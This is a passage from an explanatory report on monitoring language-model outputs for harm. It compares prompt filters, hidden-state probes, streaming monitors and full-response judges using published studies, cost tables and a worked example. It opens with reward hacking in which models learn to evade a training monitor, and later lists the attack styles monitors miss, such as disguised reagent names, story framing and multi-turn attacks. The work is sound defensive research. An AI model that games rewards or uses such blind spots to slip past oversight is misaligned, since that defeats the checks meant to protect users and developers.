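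Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. Strong ones suppressed more of it but also put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor, and in some runs the model ended up giving almost no correct answers. The researchers recommend capable judges and sensitive thresholds, even if this means more false alarms. They also recommend easier problems, which give correct answers more chance to compete with hacks. For probes, they suggest dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. This prevented the shift in hidden states, although hacks that the probe already missed could still spread. None of their methods eliminated hacking without some loss of performance, and larger models may find subtler ways to evade a monitor.

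A developer can also leave the signal out of the reward and use it only to decide when to pause a run or return to an earlier checkpoint. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for lowering the signal, so it should stay informative for longer. It can still become less informative, because a developer who keeps restarting a run until the signal stays low is selecting for models that don't raise it.

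## How does early warning compare with checking outputs?

A provider can check for harm before the model writes anything, while it is writing, or after it has finished. Blocking at the prompt stops many requests the model would have handled safely. Checking about a third of the response gives most of the accuracy of checking all of it, though the harm may already have begun by then.

### Prompt, partial response and full response

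Mishra and colleagues published the most direct comparison in October 2026. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and used a language model to judge whether each of 41,944 responses complied with a malicious intent. The prompts came from public collections that had already labelled them.

The prompt label and the response label agreed on only 50.46% of the pairs. Because so few responses were harmful, chance would produce about 47% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.06, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge's errors can't explain the low agreement, since two people who labelled 1,050 of the responses agreed with the prompt labels only 57% to 61% of the time.

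The published totals show roughly where the disagreement lies:

| Prompt label | Harmful responses | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | about 1,490 | about 20,730 |
| Benign | about 50 | about 19,680 |

A filter that blocked every prompt labelled malicious would prevent about 97% of the harmful responses, but it would also block about half of the safe ones. Only about one in 15 prompts with that label leads to a harmful response, so it makes more sense to check the responses to these prompts than to assume they will be harmful.

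The agreement is low partly because of what the labels mean. Only 520 of the roughly 3,180 malicious prompts came from a collection of harmful instructions. The rest came from collections of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a system's instructions. An injection may not ask for anything harmful, so a safe response to an injection is less surprising than one to a request for a weapon.

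A prompt label also can't show which model will fail. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, but 159 of those drew one from only a single model, and just 18 from all seven. A signal from the model itself, such as its hidden states, could in principle distinguish the models that will fail on a prompt from those that won't.

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with full responses, and tested them with the response missing, cut short or complete. They scored the classifiers by AUPRC, which is roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.036 here.

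| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and full response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

With the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response scores. Llama Guard, the best of them, rose from 0.052 to about 0.78. Most of the improvement in the other four came from the first 10%.

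Those four classifiers also did far better than chance when given only the prompt, but slightly more than half of their alarms were false. The comparison may understate how well prompt filters can work, because all five classifiers had been trained on full responses. Mishra and colleagues did not train one on prompts only.

These results show that a partial response contains most of the evidence, but they don't show that this evidence appears before the harm. Nobody marked where the harmful text began, and a model that starts helping in its first sentence may have done serious damage by the 30% point. A live monitor also couldn't check at exactly 30%, because a response's final length is unknown until it ends. It would have to check at fixed intervals, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Mishra and colleagues did not run such a monitor from start to finish, so their results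 don't show how many safe responses it would stop or how much harmful text it would let through.

### Streaming monitors

A streaming monitor gives a verdict at each new token. A judge trained on complete responses works badly on unfinished text. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), Li, Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge complete responses, and its F1 score, averaged over harmful and benign responses, was 92.8 out of 100. When they ran it on the response as it grew, the score fell to 78.6. It still caught 98% of harmful responses, but only 68% of its alarms were correct, probably because each safe response now gave it many chances to raise a false alarm.

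Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, was trained on 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label for every token. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and software then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. The monitor stops a response after counting a set number of harmful tokens. Raising that number increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%.

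At its best setting, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 97.5. Li and colleagues report that their monitor needed only the first 18% of a response's tokens on average. This doesn't show that the monitor can forecast harm, because the rule can't trigger until the monitor has counted harmful tokens. Harmful words were also spread fairly evenly through the harmful responses, so in many cases the harm must have started near the beginning. The monitor flagged 2.3% of safe responses, which matters little in a dataset where 44% of responses are harmful. If only 3.66% were harmful, the rate Mishra and colleagues found, nearly four in ten alarms would be false.

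The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a method of labelling Qwen3Guard-Stream's training data that favours detection over forecasting. To find where a response becomes unsafe, the developers sampled continuations from each token and looked for points where at least 85% were unsafe or controversial. They then kept only the points where a larger model judged the text so far to be already unsafe. This second step removes the cases an early-warning system needs, in which the text is still harmless but most continuations are not.

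It works well as a detector. In nearly 86% of 813 responses, its first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. Its average F1 score was only about two points below that of the version that reads complete responses.

### Forty tokens early, for the wrong reason

A monitor can raise an alarm long before a response turns harmful and still provide no information about that response. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested a streaming monitor on 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

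On the harmful responses, the first version of the monitor raised its first alarm a median of 40 tokens before the onset. This lead time overstates its value as early warning, because the monitor flagged the harmful response but not the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%, so its alarms depended mostly on the prompt, which the two responses shared.

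This is because about 98% of the harmful responses in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the monitor could usually get the right answer without reading any further. Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the monitor on 106,000 new responses in matched pairs, in which half of the harmful responses began harmlessly, and then averaged its weights with those of the original. The average F1 score on six public benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%.

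Averaging the two versions lost some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round of the same work, the retrained copy alone caught 72.6% of the onsets within responses, compared with 47.6% for the average. But the copy scored lower on the benchmark, at 76.3 against 81.0, so a developer who chose by benchmark score would pick the one that is worse at detecting when a response turns harmful.

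### What it costs to watch every token

Repeatedly running a full-response judge takes a lot of computation because it rereads the same text. The Qwen3Guard developers simulated this by resubmitting the response after every 32 tokens. For a 512-token response, the judge would read 32 + 64 + … + 512 = 4,352 tokens, or 8.5 times the length of the response. A streaming monitor reads each token once. HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when monitoring 64 responses at once on a single H100 graphics processor.

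A monitor can add a lot of computation but little delay. The Streaming Content Monitor checks one token while the language model generates the next. In a test with a monitor and a model of the same size, checking took 1.22 milliseconds per token and generation took 1.25, so the user would hardly notice a delay. But the provider would be running two models of that size instead of one.

*AERIC* doesn't need the second model because it reads hidden states that the language model already computes. It combines three linear classifiers with only 387 trained parameters in total. One estimates whether harmful text is about to begin, another checks for signs that the response will stay safe, and the third measures how far the response has drifted from safe answers to similar prompts.

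The developers compared the monitors on 63 harmful prompts, with responses from Qwen3 8B limited to 64 tokens:

| Monitor | Added response time |
|---|---|
| AERIC | 2.34% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion parameters | 79.40% |
| ShieldGemma, rerun every 8 tokens | 158.73% |
| WildGuard, rerun every 8 tokens | 216.74% |

The 79.40% delay was measured with everything running on one graphics processor. A provider that ran the monitor on separate hardware could avoid much of that delay, but would still have to pay for the computation.

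There is much better evidence that AERIC needs little compute than that it gives early warning. With Qwen3 8B, its AUROC was 0.71 on subtly harmful dialogue and 0.86 on harmful advice, compared with 0.68 and 0.82 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But AERIC's figures use its score at the end of the response, when any harm has already appeared.

A second test did measure timing. On one set of harmful prompts, AERIC flagged 64% of responses within 64 tokens and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 11%, but the test did not check whether the responses were harmful. If the model refused most of the requests, 11% might be closer to the true share of harmful responses. AERIC had already flagged 57.5% of responses by the eighth token, so it may be reacting mainly to the prompt, like the first version of HaloGuard 2.0. Part of AERIC learned from matched safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts, which should make it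 rely less on the prompt, but only a test on such pairs would show whether it does.

### Cheap probes in front of larger classifiers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built systems in which a probe that uses little compute selects cases for a larger model to examine. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors Claude's hidden states during every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses.

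Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month without acting on its verdicts. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. They also paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on most of a set of dangerous questions:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
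| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One large classifier on every exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found too few jailbreaks against the last three systems to rank them on security. But the system in the second row needs more than 40 times as much extra computation as the one in the last row. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the last system adds about 1% to computation.

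The savings arise because the probe needs little compute, not because it predicts harm. Its training gives almost no weight to the parts of a response that the probe scores as harmless, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless even if the response later becomes dangerous. The probe also adds information to the large classifier. Combining the two let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the large classifier's than a smaller text classifier's scores were.

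Google DeepMind's probes can flag a request before the model responds, because they use only the user's input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that now protect Gemini in public use. The paper's combined system uses the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and sends the uncertain cases, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This system had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error overlapped, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything.

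The two components have different weaknesses:

| Type of input | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| *Missed attacks* | | |
| Short, direct attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks within very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
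| Attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

If the probe gives a disguised attack a very low score, it never reaches Flash. Probes can also fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. A simple linear probe trained on short inputs missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones, and fixing this took a different design. These percentages measure how well dangerous requests are recognised, not whether Gemini would have answered them.

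### The options side by side

| Option | Access needed | Time of alarm | Cost | Typical misses | Consequence of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking at the prompt | Prompt text | Before the response | One short check | Harm that appears only in the response | The user loses an answer that would have been safe |
| Probe on hidden states | The model's internal computations | Before or during the response | Almost nothing | Unfamiliar inputs and new attacks | An extra check, or a lost answer if the probe acts alone |
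| Streaming output monitor | Prompt and text so far | Usually at or soon after the onset | A second model reads every token once | Coded language, harm spread over several turns | A safe answer stops partway |
| Full-response judge | Prompt and finished text | After the last token | One full reading, plus a delay if the provider holds the text back | Coded language, harm spread over several turns | The user loses a finished, safe answer |
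| Probe, then output monitor | Internal computations and text | After the second check | A few per cent of checking everything | Whatever the probe misses | A short delay, unless both are wrong |

### A worked example

Suppose a provider handles a million responses, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its output monitor catches 95% of harmful responses, flags 0.2% of safe ones and uses one unit of compute per response. An early signal flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of safe ones, using a thousandth of a unit per response. The provider sends only the responses flagged by the early signal to the output monitor.

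The early signal passes 900 harmful responses and 49,950 safe ones to the output monitor, about 5% of the traffic. The output monitor uses 50,850 units and the early signal uses 1,000. If their errors are independent, the output monitor catches 855 of the 900 harmful responses.

| Arrangement | Cost in units | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Output monitor on everything | 1,000,000 | 50 |
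| Output monitor on a random 5% | about 51,000 | about 950 |
| Early signal first | 51,850 | 145 |
| More sensitive early signal first | 201,780 | 69 |
| More sensitive early signal, stronger output monitor | 804,120 | 30 |

In the fourth row, the provider lowers the early signal's threshold so that it flags 98% of harmful responses and 20% of safe ones. In the last row, the provider also switches to an output monitor that costs four times as much and catches 99%.

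The early signal cuts the cost by about 95% but nearly triples the number of missed failures, from 50 to 145. Of those 145, 100 never reach the output monitor, so improving that monitor can't recover them. Total misses would be 100 if the output monitor's 50 misses were all among those 100, and 150 if none were. A provider might accept 95 more missed failures if they were rude language, but not if they were instructions to make a nerve agent.

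False alarms would also fall, from 1,998 to about 100 if the two monitors' errors are independent. The real reduction would be smaller, because a safe answer about poisons is likely to set off both monitors. The provider could give up some of this reduction by lowering the output monitor's threshold, which would catch more of the harmful responses that reach it. This helps explain how a combined system can outperform its second stage alone. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe followed by a classifier was more secure than the classifier alone, at a hundredth of the cost and with the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations.

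### The case for each

The main advantage of an output monitor is that it evaluates text the model has already written, so a reviewer can read the flagged passage and decide whether the alarm was right. An early alarm concerns text that the model hasn't written yet, so checking it means sampling many continuations. An output monitor can also let through a safe response to a risky prompt. In the data from Mishra and colleagues, at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and a prompt filter would have blocked them all.

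Output monitors also miss some harmful behaviour. Attackers have persuaded models to call chemical reagents "food flavourings", so the answer looks harmless to a monitor that can't see the prompt. Harm spread over many turns is hard to detect too. In tests by Yan and colleagues, five classifiers that judged each turn separately detected it late on average.

Output monitors act only after the model has written something harmful, but a chatbot provider can still keep that text from the user by displaying output with a lag. If a monitor reliably detects harm within 30 tokens of its onset, showing everything 30 tokens late gives the same protection as a 30-token early warning. In the AERIC tests, Qwen3 8B took about 1.2 seconds to write up to 64 tokens, so an early warning of that length would save the user a delay of roughly 0.6 seconds. Lenin and colleagues recommend such a buffer for the most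 severe kinds of harm.

Early signals are more useful when holding an action for review can't make up for a later warning. A monitor can check an agent's next action before it takes effect, but if the agent has already spent an hour copying customer records for a harmful purpose, stopping the final step may be too late. Staff may also need hours to investigate, which is why the 30-hour gap in OpenAI's replay matters. However, early alarms will also interrupt some people and agents who would have done nothing wrong.

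### What an early signal must add

An early signal is worth adding to an output monitor only if it saves money without letting through too many more failures, or if it stops failures that the output monitor misses or catches too late. A fair test compares the output monitor with and without the early signal at the same total number of false alarms.

Suppose an output monitor alone stops 80 of 100 failures in time while interrupting 1% of safe conversations. The provider adds an early signal but keeps the total interrupted at 1%. The early signal takes up half of that, so the provider has to raise the output monitor's threshold, and the output monitor then stops only 74 failures. The early signal stops 15. If 11 of those are among the 74, the two together stop 78, which is fewer than the output monitor stopped alone. If only 6 are, they stop 83. The early signal is equally accurate in both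 cases, so the provider can't tell whether it is worth adding by testing it alone.

The signal should also beat a simple check of the prompt. A signal from the response should distinguish a response that turns harmful from a safe response to the same prompt, which the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 rarely did. A signal that comes before the response can't do this, so it should instead be better than a classifier that reads only the prompt at predicting which prompts this particular model will fail on.
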